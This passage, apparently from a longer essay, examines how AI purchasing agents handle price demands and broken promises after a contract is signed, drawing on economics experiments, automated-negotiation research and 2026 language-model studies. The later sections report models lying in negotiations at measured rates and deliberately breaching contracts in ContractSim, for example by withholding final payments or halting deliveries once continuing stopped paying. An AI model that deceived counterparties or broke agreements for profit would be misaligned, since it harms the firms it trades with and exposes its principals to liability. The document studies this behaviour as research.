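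Suppose the buyer's agent in the supply deal forces the price from $10 to $9, saving $1,000 a month. If this made poor work 46 percentage points more likely, as in the laboratory, the buyer would lose money overall if a month of poor work cost it more than about $2,200. The effect could be smaller in the supply deal, because a supplier that wants to keep the contract might be more careful than a student who never knowingly deals with the same buyer again.

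Buyers in this experiment did best with a fixed price that they raised when costs were high. They earned 85.4 points on average this way, compared with 80.8 with a price range. This suggests that a contract at $10, with an increase when costs rise, is better for the buyer than one that sets a price "between $10 and $11.50". But both sides in the experiment could see the seller's cost. The buyer in month four can't see it, and would need proof that it had risen before agreeing to pay more.

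Sellers' reactions also depend on what the buyer says beforehand. In another version, buyers who chose a price range could make a non-binding announcement of what they planned to pay at each cost level. Among price-range deals with low costs, the share with poor quality was 12% when buyers had this option, down from 23% without it. Buyers who announced a high price and then paid a low one got much more poor work, while those who announced nothing did about as well as those who announced low prices. A language-model agent that opens with friendly hints of a generous price could therefore do more harm than one that says nothing about price.

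### Asking for more after signing

In *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, Bartling and Schmidt (2012) studied the opposite case, in which the seller can ask for more. A buyer and a seller agree on a price for delivery on Wednesday before they know which day will suit the buyer. If another day suits the buyer, the goods are worth 100 points on that day but only 50 on Wednesday. The buyer can ask to switch to that day, and the seller can then demand a surcharge. If the buyer refuses to pay it, the seller delivers on Wednesday at the original price.

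A second group bargained over the same amounts, with the same payoffs if they failed to agree, but had never signed a contract. A purely selfish seller would ask for 49 or 50 points in either group. Sellers with a contract asked for 14.9 on average, and those without one asked for 27.0. About one in five sellers with a contract changed the day without charging extra, nearly always when the new day cost them no more than Wednesday. So these sellers mostly distinguished between passing on a cost and taking advantage of a request.

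Buyers with a contract also rejected small surcharges more often. They rejected 10 of 171 surcharges of 25 points or less, while buyers without a contract rejected 1 of 77. Every buyer who refused gave up money, since the better day was worth 50 points more.

Bartling and Schmidt also had sellers compete for the first contract, which lowered the initial price from 64.3 to 24.8 points. When the day changed, the winning sellers asked for an average surcharge of 35.6. A buyer who accepted it paid about 60 in total, compared with about 79 without competition. Bargaining hard at the start still saved buyers money, but sellers tried to take back about half of the discount when the day changed. An agent that judges its success by the price at signing will miss this later increase.

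The published version, *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2015), reports that having a contract limited sellers' surcharges whether or not they had competed for it. Fehr and colleagues had found that competition mattered a great deal, so it is unclear when people consider a price fair enough to hold back from charging more.

### Keeping a relationship going

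Most of these experiments deliberately prevent people from building relationships. Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr (2004) allowed relationships to form in a laboratory labour market. The market had ten workers and seven firms, so some workers were always without a job. In each of 15 periods, firms offered wages and asked for a level of effort between 1 and 10. Under one of three sets of rules, the experimenters enforced the agreed effort. Under the other two, workers could accept the wage and then put in as little effort as they liked.

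Without enforcement, workers put in more effort when traders could recognise each other. Effort averaged about 7 when everyone kept the same identification number, but a little over 3 when the numbers changed every period. Firms that could recognise a good worker made private offers to the same person again, shared the gains roughly equally, and stopped hiring anyone who had performed badly. The best relationships started with generous pay and high effort instead of building up from small tests. When the experimenters enforced effort, most firms made public offers and didn't mind who accepted.

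This supports the theory that suppliers behave better when they have something to lose. People in this market lost money when they were out of work, and they lost more if their job had paid well. A purchasing agent that reopened the bidding every month, or used a new account for each order, would not give a supplier that reason to behave well.

Relationships also have to survive mistakes. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment in which a computer randomly reversed some of the players' choices. In the main version, each choice had a one-in-eight chance of being reversed. After each round there was a seven-in-eight chance of another, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. Players saw the move their partner ended up making but not the one the partner had intended.

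When the payoff from cooperation was high enough, the most successful players were lenient, meaning they didn't retaliate after the first defection. Many were also forgiving, and tried to return to cooperation after punishing someone. The error rate helps to explain why leniency worked. A player who always means to cooperate still appears to defect in one round out of eight. A player using tit-for-tat retaliates each time, but one who waits for two defections in a row retaliates only after two consecutive errors, which have a 1 in 64 chance of occurring in any given pair of rounds.

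If the buyer's agent waits for two defections in a row before responding, a supplier that discovers the rule can ship short every second month. The agent can avoid this by deducting the price of the missing units every time and considering leaving only after a second or third short delivery.

### Firms outside the laboratory

Businesspeople described a similar patience in Stewart Macaulay's 1963 study of 68 businessmen and lawyers in Wisconsin. One said that when a problem came up, you telephoned the other man and dealt with it, because you wouldn't keep his business by quoting contract clauses. Purchasing agents expected that they could cancel an order if they paid the main expenses the seller had already incurred. They often used the phrase "cancelling the order" for what a lawyer would have called a breach of contract.

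Macaulay relied on what people told him, so his study doesn't show how often they actually accepted changes. It still shows a risk for an agent that has only the written contract. If the agent treats a cancelled order as a betrayal and sends a formal demand, it may offend a customer who was following the usual practice in the trade. A principal could reduce this risk by telling the agent which changes its own staff normally accept.

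Recent tariffs gave firms a real reason to ask for more. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed businesses in its region in May 2025, around three-quarters of those with higher costs from tariffs had passed on at least part of the increase. Nearly a third of manufacturers and about 45% of service firms had passed on all of it. Some had also raised prices on goods and services that the tariffs did not affect.

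A supplier that blames tariffs may therefore be telling the truth about its costs but still asking for more than they justify. In the supply deal, proof that a unit now costs $7.50 instead of $7 would not justify charging $1.50 more. The buyer's agent should check the size of the cost increase as well as its cause. The survey covered prices in general, so it can't show how many firms broke a fixed-price agreement or what their customers did in response.

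Rocco Macchiavello and Ameet Morjaria (2015) studied Kenyan exporters who sold roses directly to foreign buyers, mostly without enforceable contracts. The exporters could also sell at auction in the Netherlands, where prices rise and fall sharply with the season, so the researchers could observe both deliveries and the temptation to break a deal. An exporter that kept supplying its regular buyer when the auction price was high gave up a quick profit. The largest profit it gave up is a minimum estimate of what the relationship was worth to it. This matches the theory, where G had to be smaller than the value of future trade. By this measure, older relationships were worth more.

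Violence after Kenya's disputed election in December 2007 made it hard for some exporters to harvest and transport their flowers. They couldn't supply everyone, so their choices showed which buyers they most wanted to keep. Deliveries held up better in relationships of middling age than in newer or older ones. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this by reputation. A new relationship isn't yet worth much, and in an old one the buyer already knows that the exporter is reliable. In between, the relationship is valuable and the buyer is still learning whether the exporter is reliable.

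A shortfall during a crisis is therefore harder for a buyer's agent to interpret. A supplier of ten years may deliver less than a supplier of two years because it expects an old customer to understand. An agent that compared only the delivery figures might drop its most reliable partner. But the supplier can rely on this understanding only if it expects the agent to consider their history.

Strangers have to rely partly on each other's public records. Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser, John Swanson and Kate Lockwood (2006) measured the value of such a record on the auction site eBay. Swanson, an established dealer, sold matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new names with little or no history. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his usual name. Because anyone can open a new account on the site, honest newcomers have to accept lower prices until they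 build a record, and the 8.1% is a rough estimate of that loss.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave some of the new names one or two negative reviews and found no effect on what buyers would pay. So buyers paid the dealer more for a good record, but a short bad one hardly reduced the already lower prices they paid a new seller. If buyers' agents read ratings the same way, a cheated buyer can't expect one bad review to deter the seller. An agent could check every review before every purchase, which most people don't have the patience to do, but it would still need a rule for how much one complaint should count.

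### Replacing resentment with a rule

People's resentment of forced price cuts deters others from attempting them, partly because everyone knows about it. A buyer of printed pens can guess that some wholesalers will hang up if pressed for one. A firm could try to get the same effect by telling its AI agent to refuse any forced price cut, however much money it loses by refusing. But the other party can't see a rule in a private prompt, and the firm can change it in a minute. To deter anyone, the firm would have to publish the rule or write it into the contract, and then be seen to follow it even when doing so loses money.

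A fixed rule also can't adjust to context as people do. In Bartling and Schmidt's experiment, sellers often charged nothing extra for a change that didn't raise their costs. In Fehr and colleagues' experiment, buyers usually paid more when costs had actually risen. An agent told to refuse all changes would block both kinds of adjustment. It needs separate instructions for changes that cover a proven cost and changes that only move money from one side to the other.

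When an agent deals with a person, perhaps only the person will feel resentment, and how strongly is uncertain. Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) had people respond to proposals for splitting $10, where a rejection left both sides with nothing. People rejected unfair splits from a human more often than the same splits from a computer. A supplier's staff might therefore take a price cut less personally if software announces it. But the computer in that experiment kept no money for itself or anyone else, whereas a purchasing agent saves money for a firm that the staff can identify and blame.

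## Automated negotiation research and agents that can back out

Computer scientists were writing programs that make deals long before language models existed. Programs don't resent broken deals, so resentment could not help keep those deals in place. In the contract net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, a program that had assigned a task to another could cancel it with one message, even after the other had done part of the work. This caused no trouble because all the programs served the same goal. When programs began to trade for different owners, most designers made every deal binding.

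### Paying to leave

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) analyses a type of contract between a fully binding one and no commitment. The contract sets out what each side must do, the price, and a penalty for each side. Either side can leave at any time by paying its penalty to the other, which ends both sides' obligations. A penalty of zero means there is no commitment, while a very large penalty makes the contract binding in practice.

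Suppose the supply contract lets the supplier leave by paying $2,000 for each month that remains. The buyer would lose that much each month if it had to buy 1,000 units at $12 instead of $10, and a court would award roughly the same amount.

| Supplier's cost per unit | Supplier's month if it ships at $10 | Supplier's month if it pays and leaves | Joint gain if it ships | Joint gain if it leaves |
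|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | $3,000 | −$500 | $7,000 | $3,500 |
| $10.50 | −$500 | −$2,000 | $3,500 | $2,000 |
| $12.50 | −$2,500 | −$2,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 |

At a cost of $10.50, the supplier loses less by shipping than by leaving, so it ships. Shipping is also better for the two firms together, because the supplier can still make the units for less than the other source charges. At $12.50, the supplier does better to pay the $2,000 and leave. The buyer then gets its units elsewhere for $12, which is less than the supplier would have spent to make them. With the penalty, the buyer still gains $4,000 a month, as it would have under the original deal.

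When the supplier demands $11.50 in month four, the buyer's agent can therefore reply that the supplier is free to leave if it pays $2,000 a month. The agent doesn't need to know the supplier's unit cost, because the supplier will stay at $10 whether it is bluffing or its costs have risen to $10.50. The buyer gains $4,000 in both cases. If bluffs and real hardship are equally likely, it could expect to gain an average of $3,250 by asking for proof.

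But the supplier in hardship then bears the whole loss, so it would probably want a higher price at the start for taking that risk. A supplier close to bankruptcy may also be unable to pay the penalty, in which case the buyer is protected only if it already holds a deposit.

The size of the penalty matters too. If it were $300, the supplier with costs of $10.50 would leave, and the two firms together would lose $1,500 a month. If it were $4,000, the supplier with costs of $12.50 would keep making units the buyer could get for less elsewhere, unless the buyer accepted between $2,000 and $2,500 to release it.

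A penalty that was right at signing can also become wrong later. If the other source raises its price to $13, a $2,000 penalty leaves the buyer $1,000 a month short. The supplier with costs of $12.50 would still back out, even though it is now the cheaper producer. Sandholm and Lesser warn that the party that backs out may gain less than the other loses. The firms could reduce this problem by linking the penalty to a published market price.

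By the same reasoning, the buyer's penalty for leaving is $1,500 a month, which is what the supplier would lose by having to sell its units for $8.50 instead of $10. The buyer would then leave only if it found a source that charged less than $8.50.

Because the contract lets the supplier pay to exit, an agent that receives the payment should not record the exit as a broken promise or punish the supplier by refusing to deal with it again.

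### Why each side may wait for the other

The two firms could instead list in advance the events that would change the price. Sandholm and Lesser see three problems with this for automated agents. A firm may not foresee every event, or may find it too much work to program them all. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of events. And if only one side can observe an event, it may lie about it, as the supplier might about its costs. A penalty for backing out avoids all three problems, because each side decides for itself whether leaving is worth the money.

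Sandholm and Lesser also show that letting a party back out by paying a penalty can make a deal possible where no binding contract would work. In their example, a buyer needs a task done and expects a later offer from someone else at a price between 0 and 100, with every price equally likely. The seller likewise expects a later offer between 0 and 110. If they wait, the buyer will pay 50 on average and the seller will earn 55, so no binding price suits both.

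If they sign at 52.5, with a penalty of 26.25 for the buyer and 30 for the seller, the buyer can still leave for a very cheap offer and the seller for a very high one. The buyer's expected cost falls to 44.94 and the seller's expected income rises to 59.81.

These figures allow for a flaw in the design. A buyer that thought only about its own offers would leave for any price below 52.5 − 26.25 = 26.25. But if the seller is about to leave anyway, the buyer can wait, save its own penalty and collect the seller's. Let p be the chance that the seller leaves. When both must decide at the same time, and both pay if both leave, the buyer pays its penalty for certain but benefits from leaving only if the seller would have stayed. It therefore leaves only if

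(1 − p) × (contract price − outside price) > penalty.

In equilibrium, p is about 0.18 and the buyer holds out for an offer below 20.50. The seller waits for an offer above 90.24 instead of 82.50. Suppose the buyer could get the task done elsewhere for 22, and the seller could earn 88 elsewhere. Each would gain by paying its penalty and leaving, but both stay, hoping the other will leave first, and together they lose 66.

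The same thing could happen in the supply deal. A supplier with costs of $12.50 loses $2,500 a month by staying and would pay $2,000 to leave. If it thinks the buyer has more than a one-in-five chance of leaving soon, it keeps shipping at a loss.

Waiving the penalties when both sides leave doesn't stop them from waiting longer than they should. Making one side announce its decision first removes only the other side's reason to wait. If only one side can afford to leave, that side has no reason to wait, but the other loses its flexibility.

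Even with this waiting, Sandholm and Lesser prove that, under fairly mild conditions, for any binding contract there is a contract with penalties that gives both sides a higher expected payoff. The proof assumes that both sides know the odds of each outside offer, that they care only about their average profit, and that whoever leaves pays the penalty.

### A record of who owes what

Before an agent can apply a penalty, it has to know what each side owes. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Munindar Singh developed a way to write this down as commitments, and later researchers built negotiation protocols on it. A commitment names a debtor, a creditor, a condition and a promised result. For example, a supplier (the debtor) commits to a buyer (the creditor) to deliver 1,000 units by the 28th at $10 each if the buyer orders by the 1st. Once the buyer places the order, the supplier owes the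 delivery unconditionally.

Only certain operations can change the record:

- Create: the debtor takes on a commitment.
- Discharge: the debtor does what it promised, which ends the commitment.
- Cancel: the debtor withdraws from the commitment.
- Release: the creditor lets the debtor off.
- Delegate or assign: a new debtor or a new creditor takes over.

A message announcing that the price is now $11.50 is none of these, so the supplier still owes 1,000 units at $10. If the buyer accepts the new price, it releases the supplier from the old commitment and the supplier creates a new one. Protocols can also restrict cancelling, for instance by allowing it only if the supplier commits to paying $2,000.

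If the other party claims that "we settled in March" on extra freight, the agent can easily check such a record for the operation that added the charge. The agent still has to object to any invoice that differs from the record, because a court may treat payment as acceptance.

The wording of a commitment matters a lot when software applies it literally. If the buyer has committed to pay $10,000 once 1,000 units arrive, a delivery of 940 units triggers no payment. A commitment to pay $10 for each unit received would result in a sensible payment of $9,400.

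Commitment protocols work best when both agents use the same formal language. But language-model agents usually settle terms in ordinary prose, and two agents may draw different lists of commitments from the same email. They could avoid some disputes by comparing their lists before signing.

### Simulated factories that fall short

Since 2010, researchers have entered programs in the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). In its Supply Chain Management League, each agent runs a factory that buys its inputs from some agents and sells its output to others. For several years, factories in the league could fail to deliver what they had promised.

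Mohammed, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues (2023), in *Supply Chain Management League (std-collusion)*, set out how the simulator dealt with this. When a contract fell due, the simulator moved the goods and the money itself. If the seller had too little stock, the simulator calculated a breach level:

breach level = (quantity promised − quantity in stock) / quantity promised.

A factory that had promised 1,000 units and had 940 in stock would get a breach level of 0.06. The simulator published this figure on a board that every agent could read, together with the factory's name and whether it lacked goods or money. The factory then had to buy the missing units on a spot market at above-average prices, which were higher for factories that used the market often. A buyer that couldn't pay went bankrupt immediately.

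Other agents could see from the public list whom to be careful with, but the list didn't include reasons. A factory that had sold its stock to someone else looked the same as one whose own supplier had failed to deliver. A factory that had the goods couldn't withhold them to demand a higher price, because the simulator would take them.

The organisers simplified this in 2024. According to *Supply Chain Management League (Standard)* (Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues, 2025), the simulator now fulfils every contract, and a seller that promised too much pays a penalty for the shortfall. The penalty represents the cost of urgently finding the goods elsewhere. Because the customer always receives its full order, the current league tests how well agents avoid over-promising, but not how well they respond to a supplier that falls short.

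Cautious strategies have done well under these rules. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, report that for the second year in a row, the winners relied on rules of thumb for this particular market instead of complex models of their opponents. In the simpler of two tracks, where products perish each day, one of the three joint winners put avoiding losses ahead of seeking profit. Another shared the gains proportionately to reach agreement quickly. The winner of the other track, which has storage and later delivery dates, set its minimum prices to cover expected production and storage costs.

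The differences in score were often tiny. The three joint winners of the simpler track scored between 1.0892 and 1.0896. The 2024 winner scored higher, at 1.0915, but ANAC lists it without a rank. The 2026 edition ended in August. ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League* (2026) includes an online leaderboard of 20 agents, where two of the 2025 joint winners still rank third and fifth.

Some agents try to judge their partners. *XenoSotaAgent* (Sakaguchi and Otsuka, 2025) describes an agent that chooses between proposals partly on trust and builds up stock early to avoid shortfalls. The agent came second among the ranked entries in the more complex track, but that result can't show how much of its success came from trust.

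A buyer deciding whether to leave a supplier must also estimate what it could get from others. In another of the competition's leagues, an agent negotiates with several partners in turn, and its score depends on the combination of deals. Aydoğan and colleagues describe the two joint winners in 2025, which both scored 0.399. One estimated the chances of later deals, while the other acted as if there would be none. Ignoring later deals saves a lot of computation, but in a real market it could lead an agent to undervalue its alternatives and stay with a bad supplier.

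### Turning a record into a probability

In 2002, Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published the beta reputation system, a simple way to calculate how far to trust a partner. Let r be the number of promises a partner has kept and s the number it has broken. The system starts by treating every level of reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After r kept and s broken promises, the probability that the partner keeps the next one is

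(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

| Supplier's record | Score |
|---|---|
| No record | 0.50 |
| Three deliveries as agreed | 0.80 |
| Three as agreed, then one failure | 0.67 |
| Thirty as agreed, then one failure | 0.94 |

The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how likely each level of reliability is, given the record. After only a few deliveries, the distribution is wide and the agent still knows little. For example, after three successes and one failure, there is a 90% chance that the supplier's true reliability is between about 0.34 and 0.92.

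The agent can give old results less weight by multiplying them by a number between 0 and 1 each month. If that number is 0.9, the three good months count as 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 successes when the supplier fails in month four, and the score is 0.63. If it is 0.5, the score is 0.48. A smaller number makes the score fall further after a new failure, but also recover sooner.

Suppose the buyer gains nothing in a month when the supplier fails to deliver any units. With a score of 0.67, staying with the supplier is worth 0.67 × $4,000, or about $2,700. The buyer would gain only $2,000 elsewhere, so it stays. It should leave if the score falls below 0.5.

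A price rise to $11.50 is different because the buyer still gains $2,500 even if the supplier charges that price every month. An agent that used the same cut-off for both kinds of breach could leave a supplier when staying would earn more.

The system also handles small shortfalls poorly. It lets an agent record a partial success, so a delivery of 940 units out of 1,000 might count as 0.94 of a success and 0.06 of a failure. After three perfect months, this delivery raises the score from 0.80 to 0.82. A supplier that ships 6% too little every month would approach a score of 0.94 and look very reliable.

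The formula also treats reliability as a fixed trait, but economic models of reputation allow a party to behave well so that it can cheat later. A supplier could fill 30 small orders faithfully, reach a score of 0.97, and then keep the deposit on a large one. Weighting each delivery by its value would make this strategy more expensive.

### Scores that stop at the agreement

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2025 competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for language models, which then held 180,098 one-off negotiations with one another. A language model rated the instructions for warmth (such as friendliness and empathy) and dominance (such as firmness and self-interest). Warm agents did better overall because they reached agreement more often, although they earned fewer points than colder agents in the job and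 rental deals they made. Dominant agents got more out of their deals but more often failed to reach one.

This doesn't mean a buyer's agent should be accommodating when the supplier demands $11.50. Agents in the competition that failed to agree got no deal, but the buyer in month four already has a contract. If talks fail, the agreed price is still $10, so the buyer has much less to gain from avoiding a deadlock.

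*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with students at an elite American business school, using cases from a negotiation course. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or outperformed the students. In a case about a job offer, pairs of GPT-5 agents averaged a joint score of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for pairs of students.

The researchers also measured how often models lied. The rates were about 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but much lower for xAI's models. Newer models have replaced these and may behave differently. Still, models that bargained well were not always honest, so a buyer's agent has good reason to ask for invoices when a supplier's agent claims hardship.

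When two language models negotiate, it can be hard to tell which of them caused a bad result. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which each model bargains over a single price with a programmed counterparty. The researchers know the counterparty's price limit, urgency and style, but the model must infer them. Across 1,800 episodes for each of 13 models, the strongest nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the gain they captured.

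Zhang and colleagues can also tell the model the counterparty's hidden traits. If it then does much better, its main problem was inferring them, but if it still does badly, it was failing to act on what it knew. A similar test could show whether an agent makes good use of proof of a supplier's costs.

All three projects stop scoring when the negotiation ends, before anyone delivers or pays. TERMS-Bench also requires offers to keep moving towards the other side, so an agent can't go back on an earlier one. PieArena includes a licensing deal with payments that depend on a later approval, but it calculates payoffs from the final terms, and no agent has to make those payments.

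In a long deal, such scores would be higher for a buyer's agent that forced the price down to $9, even though the supplier would then have less reason to keep its word.

### Escrow and smart contracts

Firms can also make some changes impossible. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money and pays the supplier when the goods arrive. A smart contract is a program that can hold and release money by fixed rules without a human intermediary. It usually runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls.

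Suppose the buyer deposits $10,000 at the start of each month, and the program pays the supplier $10 for each unit received. The supplier can't collect $11.50 a unit by changing its invoice, and if it ships 940 units, it gets $9,400. The buyer can't withhold the final payment, as customers often did in Sajja and Zimmermann's simulation. The supplier could also deposit money to cover its penalty for leaving. If the buyer borrows at 10% a year, depositing $10,000 for a month costs it about $83, far less than its $4,000 gain.

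But the program needs a person or a sensor to report what arrived at the warehouse, and whoever controls that report controls the payment. The program also can't judge the quality of the units or make the supplier ship them, so a supplier that wants more money can still refuse to send next month's delivery.

The same rigidity can block changes that both firms want. If the supplier's costs rise to $10.50 and it is about to stop production, both firms would gain from a price of $11.25. If the program can only pay $10, they would have to settle the difference separately or start a new contract. Jeremy Sklaroff argued in a 2017 law review article that this inflexibility is expensive, because firms often rely on vague terms and informal adjustments when circumstances change.

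The firms could let the program change the price whenever both agents sign. This would help a supplier in real hardship, but a bluffing supplier could also hold back a delivery until the buyer's agent signs, and the program would then enforce the higher price as strictly as the old one. Requiring the principal's signature as well would at least stop the agent from giving in by itself.

In some deals, the firms may want a program that nobody can change. In the hold-up game, where a seller spent 8 adapting a unit for one buyer, the option to buy at 15 protected the seller only if the buyer couldn't later make a lower offer. A program that controlled the unit and could sell it only at 15 would rule out that offer. This could work for a digital product that the program can lock. With a physical product, the seller still has the unit in its warehouse, and the two sides can agree on a lower price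 outside the program.

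## Experiments in which language models sign and perform contracts

Most tests of negotiating programs stop when the parties agree, so they can't show whether an agent keeps its word. Three studies from 2026 also test what agents do after they agree. In ContractSim, the catering simulation by Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, language models negotiate supply contracts and carry them out over 11 weeks. Yao and colleagues had language models play the hold-up game that Hoppe and Schmitz had tested on people. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let models write contracts for a board game and compared ways of enforcing them.

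### Contracts without a plan for shortfalls

The negotiation part of ContractSim pairs a customer that has $200 with a caterer that has $20 or $40. They negotiate in ordinary English and have up to 50 rounds to agree on the prices of pizzas, pastas and soups, on five deliveries and on six payments. Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Gemini 3.6 Flash from Google, in every combination of roles.

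The models agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations. When the caterer's costs and supplies were predictable, the contracts were fairly efficient, and some were as good as any the two sides could have reached. The models did worse when the caterer faced more uncertainty. In the hardest setting, the price of mozzarella could jump from $1 to $3 between deliveries, and the caterer might receive only half the ingredients it had paid for. In that setting, only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that left both sides better off on average than no deal. A simple program that started with a high demand and gradually lowered it could reach such contracts, even though each side kept its costs and values private.

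In 14% to 32% of its agreements, depending on the model, the supplier had also passed over an earlier offer that was worth more to it than the final contract.

None of the contracts dealt with missing dishes, for example by deducting their price from the next payment or adding them to the next delivery. A buyer's agent with such a contract has no agreed remedy when 940 units arrive instead of 1,000. When the researchers warned both sides about default and suggested adding clauses for it, the models wrote more such clauses, but these did little to improve the parties' chances of being able to keep the contract.

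### Three reference players

To test performance separately, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts themselves and gave each model a programmed counterparty. This way, neither a badly negotiated contract nor an unpredictable partner could explain what the model did. They based the programs on three kinds of rational player:

- The complier earns as much as it can while keeping the contract with a probability of at least 95%. It carries on even if the other side breaks the contract.
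- The exploiter does whatever earns it most against a complier. A complying customer pays every instalment whether or not any food arrives, so the exploiting supplier takes the money and never buys any ingredients. The exploiting customer takes the food and pays nothing.
- The conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops for good.

Paying nothing is the customer's best way to exploit the caterer only if the caterer can afford to keep cooking. A caterer that starts with $20 may soon have to stop, and the customer would then get no more food. The researchers use this policy anyway to test whether a model recognises obvious exploitation and protects itself.

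The conditional complier is the standard for a cooperative agent that can defend itself. When two of them traded, the supplier fell short in 2.8% of games, always because it lacked the ingredients or the money to deliver.

### Keeping the last payment

The standard instructions told each model to perform the contract so as to maximise its own gain. They did not say whether it was allowed to break the contract. The table shows how the models behaved towards a conditional complier, which would have cooperated to the end. The customer's gain excludes its initial $200.

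| Agent | Broke the contract first, as customer | Customer's average gain | Broke the contract first, as supplier | Supplier's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | $147.10 | 41.7% | $53.90 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | $155.80 | 16.1% | $40.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | $166.10 | 28.9% | $54.70 |
| Conditional complier | 0% | $143.80 | 2.8% | $49.00 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived. It still met its obligations in 83% of payment weeks, about the rate expected from skipping one payment in six. A supplier that judged it by the first five payments would usually have found nothing wrong. Breaking the contract earned it about $22 more than a conditional complier gained, a large sum in a simulation where a supplier with a faithful customer made only $49 in profit on the whole contract.

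Some breaches were accidents. Sajja and colleagues had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' reasoning and sort the breaches by cause. It classed 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate, averaged over the three models. For suppliers, the share was 89% for Claude Opus 5, half for GPT-5.6 Sol and 28% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini usually meant to deliver but had planned badly and ran out of ingredients or cash. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer came with no usable reasoning. Still, it suggests that the same short delivery could be a mistake by one model and a calculated choice by another, and the customer couldn't see which it was.

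The timing of payments also affects who has a reason to cheat. In one test contract, the customer paid $180 in instalments of $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. By the last delivery, the supplier had only $6 left to collect, but the ingredients would cost about $24 at average prices, so it could save about $18 by not delivering. Sajja and colleagues describe a Claude Opus 5 supplier that reasoned this way. It delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then deliberately stopped.

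In the monthly supply deal, a supplier that spends $7,000 on a delivery and collects $10,000 for it doesn't face this temptation, but it would every month if its costs rose to $10,500 per delivery.

The difficulty of keeping the contract doesn't explain the breaches. The researchers varied how often a careful supplier could expect to keep it, from about 55% to about 95% of the time, and the models' breach rates stayed much the same. The rates also stayed much the same when the contract let the supplier replace missing dishes or deliver them later.

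The story around the contract made more difference, at least for one model. The researchers rewrote the catering game as a deal between a computing provider and an AI start-up and multiplied all the sums by 1,000, but kept the game's structure the same. Across both roles and all three kinds of partner, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 57% of these games, compared with 32% of the matching catering games. The rate for Gemini 3.6 Flash hardly changed. A firm that tests an agent on small lunch orders may learn little about how it would handle a large technology contract.

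Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since this test, including the two in the hold-up study, and their breach rates may be different.

### Stopping after a breach

The models were much better at defending themselves. When the other side broke the contract first, the models then breached it too in 89.5% to 100% of games. This almost always limited their losses, but some models were slow to stop.

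A supplier whose customer never paid should have bought no ingredients. GPT-5.6 Sol bought none and lost nothing. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost $11.40 on average, and Claude Opus 5 lost $19.60, about two-thirds of its average starting money. An unconditional complier, which kept trying to deliver for as long as it could, lost $28.40. Claude Opus 5 was also the customer most likely to keep paying after a supplier failed to deliver. It paid in full in 22% of the weeks that followed and ended up about $16 worse off than a conditional complier.

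An exploiter that delivers nothing is easy to recognise. The test doesn't show how the models would treat a supplier that ships 6% too little each month, or one that delivers in full but charges more.

In about 3% of each model's games as a customer, a cooperative supplier delivered too little by honest mistake before the customer had broken any terms. None of the three models ever paid that supplier in full again. Every contract in the test allowed this, through a clause that let either side stop for good after a violation. The models also had no way to ask what had gone wrong. In ordinary trade, a buyer's agent could ask, and deduct the price of the missing units.

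### Telling an agent to keep its promises

Two short additions to the prompt sharply reduced breach rates, to between 2.8% and 13.1%. One was an instruction to avoid being the first to break the contract, and to plan ahead so that the agent wouldn't be forced to. The other was a warning that the agent was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts if it broke this one, although each agent actually performed only one contract.

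Keeping promises cost the agents money. With both additions, the customers' gains fell towards those of the conditional complier, so they mainly lost what they had made by withholding payments. As a customer, Gemini 3.6 Flash still gained slightly more than the conditional complier, but only because it kept breaking some contracts. Suppliers gained much less than the conditional complier, perhaps because, to be safe, they bought too many spare ingredients.

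Other advice had no significant effect. The researchers told some models to consider several possible outcomes when planning, and told others to stop performing once the other side had clearly broken the contract. The models already stopped performing after a clear breach in nearly every game, so there was little to improve.

A principal that tells its agent only to maximise profit could therefore end up in breach without having chosen to. ContractSim has no courts and no lasting reputations, so an agent that breaks a contract loses only what the other side then withholds. A real buyer that withheld the last $10,000 would still owe it. Sajja and colleagues worry that principals may encourage profitable breaches, and they conclude that an economy of AI agents will need real institutions to discourage this. A supplier can't read the buyer's prompt, so it would be unwise to rely on the buyer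 having told its agent to honour contracts. It could ask for a deposit that covers the last payment.

### A buyer that can name a new price

A party can also exploit a deal without breaking it. In the hold-up game, a buyer with a renegotiable option can wait until the seller has spent $8,000 adapting the unit, let its right to buy at $15,000 lapse, and then offer any price it likes. This is the situation in the three studies that most resembles a supplier or buyer announcing a new price after signing.

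Yao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026. They set the game in 32 lines of business, such as snowmaking for a ski resort and water treatment for an aquarium. Each agent's instructions named its firm, told it to maximise that firm's profit, and gave the complete rules. They also stated that the two parties would never meet again. The main study had 1,440 games:

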